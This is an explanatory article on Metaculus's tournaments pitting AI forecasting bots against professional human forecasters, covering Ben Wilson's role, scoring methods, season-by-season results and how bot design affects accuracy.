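# Ben Wilson and Metaculus's tournaments comparing AI forecasting bots with human forecasters

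## Ben Wilson's role and how the tournaments are designed and scored

Metaculus is an online platform where people estimate the probability of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Since July 2024 it has also run tournaments for forecasting bots, programs that give a large language model a question, usually with some recent news, and submit a probability. Ten professional human forecasters with proven records answer some of the same questions, so their results can be compared directly with those of the best bots. The tournaments began as the AI Benchmarking series, and Metaculus renamed them FutureEval in 2026.

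Ben Wilson runs Metaculus's tournaments comparing AI forecasting bots with human forecasters. He describes himself as a research engineer at Metaculus, and *Benjamin Wilson*, a short biography from the Foresight Institute, says he is currently running FutureEval. According to Metaculus, his user account dates from November 2024, but he may have started the job earlier or later.

Other people wrote the first two analyses. Tom Liptay wrote the one for the third quarter of 2024, which Metaculus lists under the account name Tom_Metaculus. Molly Hickman and Tom Liptay (2025), in *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, covered the fourth quarter; Hickman is a technical product manager at Metaculus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Molly Hickman*. Wilson wrote the next two with his colleague John Bash: Wilson and Bash (2025), *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, and Wilson and Bash (2025),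 *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*. The two most recent comparisons list only Wilson as author: Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on the spring season, and Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

### Why the questions concern the future

Metaculus's tournaments use only live questions, whose outcomes nobody knows when the bots answer. Testing bots on past events would be quicker, because the answers are already available, but a language model may have read those answers during training or may find them through a web search. Researchers call this data leakage, and Metaculus gave it as a main reason for using live questions when it published its method in September 2024, before the results of the first tournament were in. It also promised new questions every quarter, so that nobody could train a bot on a fixed test. In its announcement of the first contest, *Q3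 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2024), Metaculus also told bot makers that unknown answers make the benchmark hard to game.

The only other way to cheat on a live question is to copy someone else's forecast, so Metaculus hid both sides' forecasts while a question was open and favoured questions that did not appear elsewhere. With this design, a season takes months and yields only a few hundred questions.

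### One tournament, step by step

The spring 2026 season, for example, ran from January 7 to April 15. Outside makers entered 111 bots and competed for $50,000, and Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own. Metaculus asked 327 questions, annulled 30, and scored the other 297. A little over half were yes/no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Others asked for a number (the average price of US gasoline in April) or a choice among several options (how March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record).

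A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later. In that time, each bot had to fetch the question, research it and submit a forecast through the site's programming interface. Outside developers could improve their bots during the season, but Metaculus left its own bots, the Metac Bots, unchanged.

For 100 of these questions, Metaculus also asked its professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it selects for a strong track record and for explaining their reasoning clearly. *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, an interview by the Federation of American Scientists, reported that a Pro at the time needed scores in the top 2% of all users and at least a year of experience. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days for each question and worked in a private tournament that the bots could not see. The bots forecast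 during the last hour and a half of those three days, so both sides' final forecasts date from the same time. One question was too ambiguous to resolve, which left 99 for the comparison.

The ten Pros could see each other's forecasts, though, and discuss them in the comments under each question, so they worked as a group. They can also use AI tools in their research. After the second quarter of 2025, Pros told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's forecasting methods had helped them more than those tools had. They are also selected forecasters with days to think, so the human benchmark is demanding.

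Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into one. For a yes/no question, it takes the median forecast. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, medians of 50%, 30% and 10% add up to 90%, so Metaculus rescales them to about 56%, 33% and 11%. For a numeric question, each forecaster submits a probability distribution, and Metaculus averages the distributions. If half the team expects gasoline at $4.00 and the other half at $4.40, the average has a peak at each price rather than a single peak at $4.20. If a team member misses a question, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the remaining members.

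### How Metaculus picks the bot team

The Pro team consists of all ten Pros, but the bot team has to be chosen from a field of a hundred bots or more, and that choice could easily skew the comparison unintentionally. With so many entrants, some will do well on any given set of questions by luck. Metaculus gave the example of tossing 100 fair coins five times each. About three will land heads every time, and anyone who picked out those three afterwards would wrongly conclude that they were biased. Similarly, a team of the ten bots that did best on the Pros' questions would owe part of its score to luck on those questions.

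Metaculus avoids this by choosing the team only on questions that the Pros did not answer. It ranks the bots by their total score on these questions and takes the top ten. Wilson and Bash compare the procedure to a qualification tournament and note that the Pros also earned their places on earlier questions.

The rule changes which bots make the team. In spring 2026, a bot named cassi finished sixth on the full leaderboard and had the fourth-highest total of any bot on the Pros' questions, but it did not make the team. Neither did jonahSingerbot, which finished tenth. Two bots outside the overall top ten, laertes and nostreambot, took their places because they had done better on the bot-only questions.

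The original 2024 rule was more elaborate. Metaculus first found the ten bots whose scores were most convincingly above average, then tested teams of different sizes on the bot-only questions to see which gave the most accurate median. The team could have as many as ten bots or as few as one, and in the fourth quarter of 2024 it had only pgodzinai, a bot by the software engineer Phil Godzin. Starting in the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash always used the top ten bots instead. They decided on this change before they knew the results.

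### From probabilities to scores

The analyses use three related scores, all based on comparison. The peer score takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average of the same logarithm for all other forecasters, and multiplies the difference by 100. A forecaster of average accuracy scores 0, and a better one scores higher. All participants' scores on a question add up to zero, so an easy question does not raise everyone's score.

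The peer score covers the whole time a question is open. The spot peer score covers a single moment, which in these tournaments is when the question closes. Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction, the median of all forecasters' predictions on a question with recent ones weighted more, averages a peer score of 14.8 on the main site. A bot that scores 14.8 in the bot tournament is not necessarily as good, because it is compared only with other bots.

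Leaderboards rank bots by the sum of their spot peer scores rather than the average. In spring 2026 the bot futuresearch had an average high enough for the top five, but it ranked 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. Its high average may have been due to skill or luck. Ranking by the sum gives makers a reason to have their bots answer every question, which makes it easier to distinguish the two.

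The head-to-head score is the one that matters for the comparison with the Pros. It is a spot peer score with only two participants, the bot team and the Pro team. For a question that resolves Yes, it is

100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability)

and for a question that resolves No, it uses the probabilities that the two sides gave to No:

100 × ln((1 − bot probability) / (1 − Pro probability))

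A negative number means the Pros did better. For the other question types, the same comparison uses the probability each side gave to the option or value that occurred.

Two questions from the fourth quarter of 2024, when pgodzinai alone represented the bots, show how the formula works. The first asked whether the lowest temperature in Miami that December would stay at or above the highest temperature in Anchorage, Alaska. The bot gave this a 12% chance and the Pros gave it 86%. It resolved Yes, so the score is 100 × ln(0.12 / 0.86), or −196.9. Because the formula uses a logarithm, confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If the bot had said 1%, the score would have been about −445.

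The second asked whether Nvidia would have the largest market capitalisation in the world at the end of 2024. The bot said 3% and the Pros said 72%. It resolved No, to which the bot had given 97% and the Pros 28%, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.97 / 0.28), or +124.3. But in its reasoning the bot put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, while the Pros had the correct figure of $3.6 trillion. Hickman and Liptay judged that the Pros had clearly done the better analysis and that the bot had been lucky.

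Under any scoring rule, a single question is too little to separate this kind of luck from skill. That takes many questions, and even a hundred is not a lot. Over 96 equally weighted questions, one result like the Miami one moves the average by about two points. As a benchmark for average deficits, if the true probability is always 50%, a forecaster who says 30% or 70% at random will lose an average of about nine points per question to one who says 50%.

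### Questions that overlap

A season's questions are also not all independent of one another. In 2024 the site asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before the end of the year. If the disease spreads, many of the answers will be Yes together, so the 15 questions reveal less about skill than 15 unrelated ones would. Metaculus answered this with weights. An independent question counts as 1, a repeated question counts as ½ the second time and ⅓ the third, and each question in a group of N logically related ones counts as

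log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

In a group of three related questions, each has a weight of 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. A group of 64, one for every team in a basketball championship, would count as about six. For questions that were merely similar, the staff used their judgment.

The weights affected rankings more early on than they do now. Midway through the first tournament, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 13th without them and 6th with them, largely because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Since the first quarter of 2025, every question in the Pro comparison has had a weight of 1, and weights apply only to some of the others. When Metaculus recalculated the spring 2026 ranking on the bot-only questions without weights, the same ten bots took the top ten places.

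### What has changed since 2024

The basic design has lasted, but Metaculus has altered a good many of the details.

| | 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | Yes/no only | Yes/no, numeric, multiple choice | Same | Same |
| Time for bots | 24 hours (Q3) | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time for Pros | Usually 1 to 3 days (Q3) | 2 days | 2 days | 3 days |
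| Choice of Pro questions | Leaning towards uncertain ones (Q4) | By hand | Random sample | Random sample |
| Bot team | One to ten bots, size set by accuracy | Top ten by total score | Same | Same |

The move to random sampling is probably the most useful of these changes. In the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash had Pro questions picked by hand to cover varied themes and avoid outcomes that depend on each other. Those were sensible aims, but the result applied only to the chosen questions. A random sample gives some information about the tournament's questions in general, though Metaculus still spaces the questions out to suit the Pros' schedules.

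In 2024 Metaculus turned numeric questions into yes/no ones, such as whether US GDP would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%, to test the bots' reasoning rather than their ability to handle a complicated interface. From 2025 the bots had to supply full distributions for numeric questions, so scores from before and after the change do not measure quite the same ability.

Bot makers could also exploit numeric questions. One question was how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. The answer had to be a whole number, but the site at first treated it as continuous. A bot could gain points without knowing anything about Airbus by putting a spike of probability on every whole number and nothing in between. A person would have had to draw each spike by hand. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution" and converts such questions to a whole-number format when it finds them. The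 site still rejects numeric forecasts that place almost no probability inside the permitted range, so bots avoid the penalty for their very worst numeric forecasts. The interface that people use blocks such forecasts too.

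## Six comparisons of bot teams with professional forecasters

Metaculus has compared a bot team with a Pro team in six seasons, and the Pros scored higher every time. Their lead was large in 2024, larger in the first half of 2025 and very small in 2026. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score on the questions both teams answered.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Shared questions | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, relative to the Pros |
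|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 113 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 96 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 96 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | – | 0.3% lower |

The 95% interval is the range of long-run averages that fit the results reasonably well. For summer 2026, Wilson reported a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would finish at least 0.26 points apart 93.5% of the time. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the approximate interval in the table.

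The last column undoes the logarithm in the score. A score of −20 corresponds to e^(−0.2), or 0.82, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. If the Pros had given 60% to the actual outcome of a yes/no question, a bot team with that score would have given it 49%, and a team with a score of −1.25 would have given it a little over 59%.

Metaculus also held a bot tournament in fall 2025, but the Pros do not appear to have taken part. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses up to May 2026, lists Pro comparisons only for the first four seasons in the table. In its spring 2026 analysis, Metaculus treats the second quarter of 2025 as the previous comparison. Nearly all of the narrowing therefore happened between those two comparisons, and it could have been gradual or sudden.

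### Why the bots trailed in 2024

In 2024 every question had a yes/no answer, which makes the bots' errors easier to identify. One possible error is poor calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, found that the third-quarter bot team tended to overestimate the probability of Yes. Events it gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. The Pros were reasonably well calibrated, though a little overconfident when they gave high probabilities. The highest fifth of their forecasts averaged 83%, and 72% of those events happened.

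A bot maker can correct a consistent bias like this by lowering the forecasts, for example from 30% to 20%. The bots' weaker discrimination was harder to fix. Discrimination is the difference between a forecaster's average probability on questions that resolve Yes and the average on questions that resolve No. A forecaster who gives 35% on every question, when 35% of the questions resolve Yes, is perfectly calibrated but has a discrimination of zero, because the forecasts don't distinguish the questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. The Pros' discrimination was 36 percentage points and the bots' was 21.

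The bots were also inconsistent across related questions. Metaculus asked separately for the probabilities that the total value of all cryptocurrencies on a certain date would exceed $1.5 trillion, that it would exceed $2 trillion, and that it would lie between the two figures. The last two probabilities should add up to the first. On average, they added up to 1.02 times the first for the Pro team and 1.24 times for the bot team. Most individual bots did considerably worse than the bot team. Liptay calls this a lack of scope sensitivity, meaning that the forecasts did not change enough with the size of the quantity in the question.

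By the fourth quarter the calibration problem had gone, at least for pgodzinai, the only bot on the team. Its discrimination was still only 26 points, against 44 for the Pros. On questions that resolved Yes, its forecasts were spread over the whole range and averaged 50%. The Pros also made forecasts further from 50%. Their lowest fifth averaged 2% and their highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for the bot. Hickman and Liptay concluded that the Pros' advantage came from better discrimination, and thought the Pros generally found better information.

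Some of Hickman and Liptay's other evidence is weaker. They looked at the five questions on which pgodzinai did worst. The bot had given each event a probability of 23% or less, the Pros had given each at least 60%, and all five happened. They point out that this would occur less than one time in a thousand if the bot's probabilities were right. But they picked these questions because the bot had done badly on them, and the same calculation can make the Pros look just as bad. On the bot's five best questions, the Pros gave probabilities of 62% to 91% to events that did not happen. If those probabilities were right, all five events would fail to happen about one time in two thousand.

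The comparison with individual bots is more convincing. In the third quarter, the Pros' median forecast beat all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the shared questions, 31 of them by a statistically significant margin. In the fourth quarter, it beat all 32 such bots, 29 of them significantly.

### The wider gap in 2025

The bots' score fell to −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025, when Metaculus began asking numeric and multiple-choice questions directly. The table shows the scores by question type since then, with the number of questions in brackets. The numeric column leaves out six questions from spring 2026 that had whole-number answers.

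| Season | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.51 (63) | −5.02 (9) | 3.47 (21) |

Wilson and Bash suggested that the new question types caused the drop, and the first-quarter numbers fit that explanation well. Multiple-choice questions were a quarter of the shared questions but accounted for more than half of the total deficit. On yes/no questions alone, the bots scored −9.8, about the same as in the two 2024 seasons that had only yes/no questions.

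The explanation fits the second quarter less well. The bots' score on yes/no questions was worse than before, and without the multiple-choice questions their overall score would still have been about −17. Wilson and Bash also suggested that the Pros had improved, because they had practised together as a team and had better AI research tools. That could lower the bots' score on every type of question, even if the bots were improving too. Wilson and Bash saw weak evidence that the bots were improving, at least on yes/no questions, partly because Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot kept falling in the rankings. That bot was an imperfect benchmark, since its prompt, news source and model had all changed slightly over time.

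It may also be that the gap did not widen. Metaculus noted after the second quarter of 2025 that a true score of −15 in all four seasons would fit the results. Each of the four intervals includes that value.

Design changes make the early seasons even harder to compare. From the fourth quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus chose the Pros' questions differently each season, and the bot team went from nine bots to one and then to ten. (Hickman and Liptay later found that the first calculation should have produced a team of ten, but said the error made no material difference.) A difference of a few points between these seasons could come from any of these changes or from luck.

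### How firm the 2026 improvement is

The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the gain is about four times the standard error of the difference and the two intervals do not overlap.

The design changes do not explain it either. By spring 2026 the Pros had more time for each question and the bots had less, which should have helped the Pros. The spring set had fewer multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, but that would have raised the bots' average only from −20 to about −18 if they had kept their 2025 scores on each type.

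Metaculus describes the result as a dramatic improvement by the bot team. The score is relative, so it would also have risen if the Pros had become worse. The bots improved on all three question types and outscored the Pros on the numeric ones, although 21 questions are too few to establish a real lead. The multiple-choice result is even less certain, because with only nine questions one score of −100 moves the average by 11 points.

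The two teams' forecasts had also become more alike. The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one for the second quarter of 2025, although the number of questions was almost the same. Calculated from the intervals, the standard deviation of the scores on single questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. It seems to have risen again in summer, since the standard error implied by Wilson's p-value is larger than spring's.

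The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the average margin was close to zero. If each team had an even chance of winning every question, the Pros would win that many less than 1% of the time. But winning more questions doesn't always mean forecasting better. If an event has a true probability of 90%, a forecaster who says 95% will beat one who says 90% nine times out of ten, by about 5 points each time. The tenth time they will lose by 69, so on average they lose by about 2 points per question.

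In both seasons of 2024, the Pros made more extreme forecasts than the bots. In the third quarter, Liptay found that the bots had many small losses and a few large wins, and that their five largest wins all came on questions where the Pros had been confident and wrong. Liptay attributed those wins to luck because the Pros' forecasts were well calibrated overall. Something similar may have happened in spring 2026, but without a similar calibration check, it is hard to know whether the Pros were unlucky or slightly too confident.

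### Individual forecasters and larger teams

Metaculus has also ranked individual Pros and bots by their total spot peer scores on the shared questions. In the first and second quarters of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. The best bot in each quarter was a simple one that Metaculus ran itself, using OpenAI's o1 model in the first and o3 in the second. On yes/no questions alone, one of Metaculus's bots came sixth in the first quarter.

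In spring 2026 nine Pros finished above every bot. Two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, came tenth and eleventh, and the last Pro came twelfth. The ninth-placed Pro averaged only slightly more points per question than GreeneiBot2 (20.57 against 20.49) but answered more questions (98 against 94). The bot Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the ten Pros but finished fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The interval around its average ran from 11 to 35, so luck may explain much of its high average.

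By summer 2026, only four Pros ranked above every bot, according to Wilson, and bots took four of the top ten places. Part of this shift may come from the number of bots, which grew from 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 173 in spring 2026 and 274 in summer. With more entrants, a few are more likely to score very well by luck. Metaculus therefore gives more weight to the team comparison, for which it chooses the bots on separate questions.

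In spring, nine of ten Pros outranked every bot, yet the two teams finished almost level. Combining forecasts appears to have helped the bots. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining may help the Pros less because they see and discuss each other's forecasts. If they already agree on most questions, their median will not be much better than a good individual forecast.

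Adding more bots to a team does not keep improving its score. In spring, Metaculus found that a team of four bots scored highest, though the differences between small teams were well within the noise. Scores fell as teams grew beyond about ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, but it gets worse when a large part of the field is weak. So the near-parity with the Pros in 2026 holds for a small selection of the best bots, and the whole field was still well behind.

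The summer result also helps answer a possible objection to the 2026 scores, that the questions may have been too easy to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If every answer had been obvious, the combined field would also have scored close to zero.

### What a lead without statistical significance means

Hickman and Liptay subtitled their analysis of the fourth quarter of 2024 "Bots Are Closing The Gap". Its main finding was that the Pros did better than the bots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Some readers objected to how the analysis presented this finding. One suggested that the summary instead give the size of the difference or the plots of discrimination. Another had skimmed the sentence about significance and thought it meant the bots were nearly as good as the Pros. On rereading it, they realized that a study with a single question could have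 had the same result.

Hickman and Liptay agreed in their reply that the title was "a bit dramatic". They still found a score of −8.9 impressive, but accepted that the change from −11.3 was small and not significant. They also said that both 2024 seasons had given null results, but the Pros' lead in the third quarter was significant (p = 0.036). The readers had the better case, because the difference between the two seasons was only about a third of its standard error, and the measured gap was roughly twice as large in the next two seasons.

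The 2026 results are not statistically significant either, but they are much more informative. The interval for the fourth quarter of 2024 extended to −18.8, so the Pros could still have been far ahead. The spring 2026 interval extends only to −4.87, a score at which the bots would have given the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros did. That rules out a gap close to those measured in 2025. The summer interval does too, though by a smaller margin. Neither result shows that the two sides are equal, and Metaculus warns against reading the spring score as a tie.

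The bots' score rose by about one point between spring and summer, which is not clear evidence of further progress. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change. The two seasons' own p-values are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. The spring value of 0.247 is one-sided, so it covers only results at least that far in the Pros' favour. The summer value of 0.935 is two-sided, so it covers differences at least that large in either direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.49 for spring.

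A season of about a hundred questions is too short to show which team is ahead when the teams are this close. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points and scores vary as much as they did in spring, the teams would need about 800 shared questions before the interval could be expected to exclude zero.

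## What makes a bot forecast well: same-prompt bots and surveys of bot makers

The best ten bots now forecast almost as well as the Pros, but the field as a whole is far behind. The difference could come from the bots' language models or from their scaffolding, which is everything a maker builds around a model: prompts, search steps, tools and the averaging of several runs. To study this, Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that differ only in their model or search tool, and surveys bot makers about how they built theirs.

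### How a Metac Bot works

Each of Metaculus's Metac Bots searches the internet once for news about the question, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs that prompt five times and submits a combination of the five forecasts. Each bot is named after its parts, so metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort and gets its news from the search service AskNews.

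The prompt for yes/no questions, which Metaculus has published, tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. It then gives the question, background, the exact resolution rules, the news summary and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also reminds the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This advice is useful in these tournaments because 80% of the yes/no questions in the second quarter of 2025 resolved No, as did 67% in spring 2026.

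The prompt has hardly changed since 2024, apart from additions for numeric and multiple-choice questions. A competitor reports in *Deploying a Forecasting Bot* that the unmodified template cost about 11 cents per question to run.

### Building and testing a bot with forecasting-tools

Competitors can start from the same design. In *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, Metaculus offered entrants in the first tournament a notebook that used a single GPT-4o prompt and news from the search service Perplexity. Wilson's Python package forecasting-tools now contains two complete bots. TemplateBot follows the Metaculus template and is cheap and fast, while MainBot does deeper research and costs more. The package also communicates with the Metaculus site and converts the model's text into a valid forecast.

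To build a bot, a competitor copies the template and writes a new class that inherits from TemplateBot. The class has one method for research and three for forecasting, and the competitor can replace any of them. Someone with a better news source only has to rewrite the research method. A scheduled job on the code-hosting site GitHub can then run the bot automatically. According to Metaculus, a basic bot takes about 30 minutes to set up with its video tutorial. Makers can also apply to Metaculus for free model credits. Some bots are much more elaborate. *metaculus-bot* has separate modules for choosing models, gathering research, combining predictions and processing numeric forecasts, but it still uses the package to call the models and reach the site.

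Testing is harder, because a tournament question may take months to resolve. *decis metaculus bot1*, a competitor's copy of the template, includes a script that avoids the wait by comparing a bot with the Community Prediction. The script runs several versions of the bot on open questions and calculates the score each would expect if the Community Prediction were the true probability. For a yes/no question, with a Community Prediction of c and a bot forecast of p, this expected score is

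100 × [c × (1 + log₂ p) + (1 − c) × (1 + log₂(1 − p))]

If the community forecast is 80%, a bot that also forecasts 80% scores 27.8, one that forecasts 60% scores 14.6, and one that forecasts 95% scores 7.6. A bot maker can therefore see within hours whether a change brings the bot closer to the community forecast. In March 2025 the script worked only for yes/no questions.

The drawback is that a bot cannot outscore the crowd in this test, even if its forecasts are better. Metaculus credits Wilson with two analyses of automated prompt engineering, in which software searches for better prompts. One analysis produced a prompt for GPT-4.1 that beat the standard prompt when Wilson scored both against the Community Prediction. But on about 350 live questions in fall 2025, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points against 4.71 for the standard prompt, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. This may be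 because the crowd's forecasts were out of date or the test questions did not resemble the tournament's.

### The same prompt with different models

Metaculus ranks the Metac Bots only against one another. Because the bots share a prompt and answer the same questions, differences between them should come mainly from their models. OpenAI's o3 clearly won in the second quarter of 2025. For spring 2026, Metaculus reported these average spot peer points per question for the top seven of its 65 bots.

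| Rank | Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1, high effort | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| 2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high effort | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2, high effort | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
| 4 | o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| 5 | DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | 7.22 | 3.84 to 10.60 |
| 6 | Grok 4.1 Fast, high effort | 6.93 | 2.83 to 11.03 |
| 7 | GPT-4.1, optimised prompt | 6.84 | 3.10 to 10.57 |

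GPT-5.1 came first, but its lead over the next few models is too small to call it the best. With 65 bots in the ranking, the winner probably also had some luck. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 finished below GPT-5.1, and o3 still came fourth, two seasons after it won. The GPT-4.1 bot in seventh place, one of the few that did not use the standard prompt, finished ahead of GPT-5.2 at standard effort.

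The evidence on reasoning effort is stronger. Many models can be set to use more or less computation for reasoning before they answer, and in spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight of them at both a standard and a higher setting. All eight scored better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference, the probability of that would be (½)⁸, or about 0.004. The true probability is probably somewhat higher, because all the pairs answered the same questions and the eight comparisons are therefore not fully independent. GPT-5.1 rose from 4.56 to 11.32, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 gained between two and three points. Results a year earlier were mixed, with o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing better with more reasoning and o3 doing worse.

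Using the same prompt for every bot makes the models easier to compare, but the prompt may suit some models better than others. The comparison also doesn't measure how well a model runs its own searches, because each Metac Bot receives one news summary and cannot follow up on it.

### Search tools

Metaculus tests search tools in the same way, by keeping the model fixed. In spring 2026, eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.47 points per question and AskNews second with 3.23, a difference well within the noise. The winner also changes from season to season. *AI Forecasting in 2026* summarises a study that found no search provider had a significant or consistent advantage across the first, second and last tournaments of 2025.

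Search may still be important. One of the eleven bots did no research, and its interval still overlapped with that of AskNews. News surely helps with questions about current events, so the test is probably too weak to detect even fairly large differences. Checking whether intervals overlap is also a crude way to compare bots that answered the same questions. Comparing two bots question by question would remove much of the variation that affects both.

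Better evidence comes from AIA Forecaster, a system from outside Metaculus. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, removing search made the system's Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so higher is worse. In another test, AIA Forecaster did better when it could search repeatedly and adjust its queries than when it searched only once.

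### The FutureEval model leaderboard

The tournaments compare models only once a season, but Metaculus also keeps a continuous ranking. *FutureEval* (2026) describes how models are ranked by running them with a fixed prompt on most open Metaculus questions. GPT-4o scores 0, and the ranking includes the Pros and the Community Prediction as baselines.

In May 2026 the best model was about 16 points behind the Pros, roughly the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The gap between the bot and Pro teams in spring 2026 was only 1.25 points, but the bot team combined ten of the best bots in the tournament, while the leaderboard ranks plain bots individually. The best models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, and Metaculus extended that trend in a straight line to estimate that plain bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. Alexander (2026), writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November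 2026, expected it sooner. He thought that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and would match top humans by the end of the year.

### Why the model seemed to matter most in 2025

In their analysis of the second quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash concluded that a bot's model matters more than its prompt, and that scaffolding helps only slightly. Their main evidence was that Metaculus's simple bots did well against bots that competitors had put far more work into.

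| Season | Best plain Metac Bot | GPT-4o Metac Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 (GPT-4o) | 4th of 55 |
| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 (o1-preview) | 17th of 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 (o1) | 44th of 45 |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 (o3) | 82nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 (GPT-5.1) | – |

The most striking result came in the first quarter of 2025, when two bots had the same basic design but one finished first and the other second from last. The main difference between them was the model. The GPT-4o bot's long fall is harder to interpret because, as Metaculus warns, ranks depend on who else takes part. A bot that joins late starts in the middle of the table with zero points, above every bot with a negative total. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot's decline was much less smooth. It dropped from 13th to 42nd, rose to 34th, then dropped to 54th.

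Wilson and Bash also compared competitors with the Metac Bot that used the same or a similar model. The winner of the second quarter, Panshul42, had much more elaborate scaffolding. It wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case, searched in six or seven steps, and combined five forecasts from three models. It scored a total of 5,899 points, against 5,131 for the plain o3 bot, and the intervals around their averages overlapped considerably.

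Few competitors clearly beat the Metac Bot that used the same model. One that did was TomL2bot, made by a former Metaculus employee who had written the original Metac Bot prompts. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged 9.53 points per question, compared with 4.59 for the Metac Bot. Another exception in 2025 was twsummerbot, which scored 5.51 points, compared with −5.53 for its Metac Bot. Good scaffolding could therefore already make a large difference, but most makers had not managed to build it.

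Cost also helped the plain bots. Most competitors in the second quarter of 2025 did not use o3 because it was expensive. Metaculus used it, and its o3 bot finished second partly because it had a better model than most of its rivals.

### How scaffolding gained weight

By fall 2025 that advantage had mostly gone, because 34 of the 39 makers who answered the season's survey were using a frontier model. Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone has such a model. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the model decides much of the ranking when some bots run o3 and others run GPT-4o, but less of it when nearly all of them run models of similar strength.

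The models may also have become better at using scaffolding, and Metaculus sees a clear shift in this since fall 2025. A bot that plans its own searches needs a model that can judge what is missing from the first results, so a weaker model may gain little from the extra steps. In fall 2025, a Metac Bot whose research step was modified to search repeatedly came 10th, four places above the best plain Metac Bot.

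*AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates how much scaffolding helps. In fall 2025, the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. At 0.9 points of model progress a month, that lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress, and Metaculus settled on nine. Alexander's estimate of six months is within that range. But these five bots were selected for doing best that season, so some of their lead is luck, and the estimate describes the best scaffolding rather than the typical kind.

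The falling rank of the plain bots is weaker evidence for scaffolding than it looks. As a share of the field, their rank fell only between the second quarter and fall of 2025. It then held steady through spring, since 14th of 134 and 18th of 173 are both just inside the top 11%. Some of the spring lead that seems to come from scaffolding may also come from newer models, because only competitors could switch models during the season. Of the ten best-placed outside makers who answered the spring survey, nine had used GPT-5.4, a newer model than any in the top twelve Metac Bots.

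### What bot makers report

Metaculus surveys bot makers after each season, and prize winners have to answer. The survey for the second quarter of 2025 had 19 responses, all from prize winners. The fall 2025 survey had 39, from 29 winners and 10 others. The spring 2026 survey had 58 responses, and Metaculus analysed the 48 from makers whose bots took part in the main tournament. For its correlations with average score, it used only the 42 bots that answered at least 100 questions.

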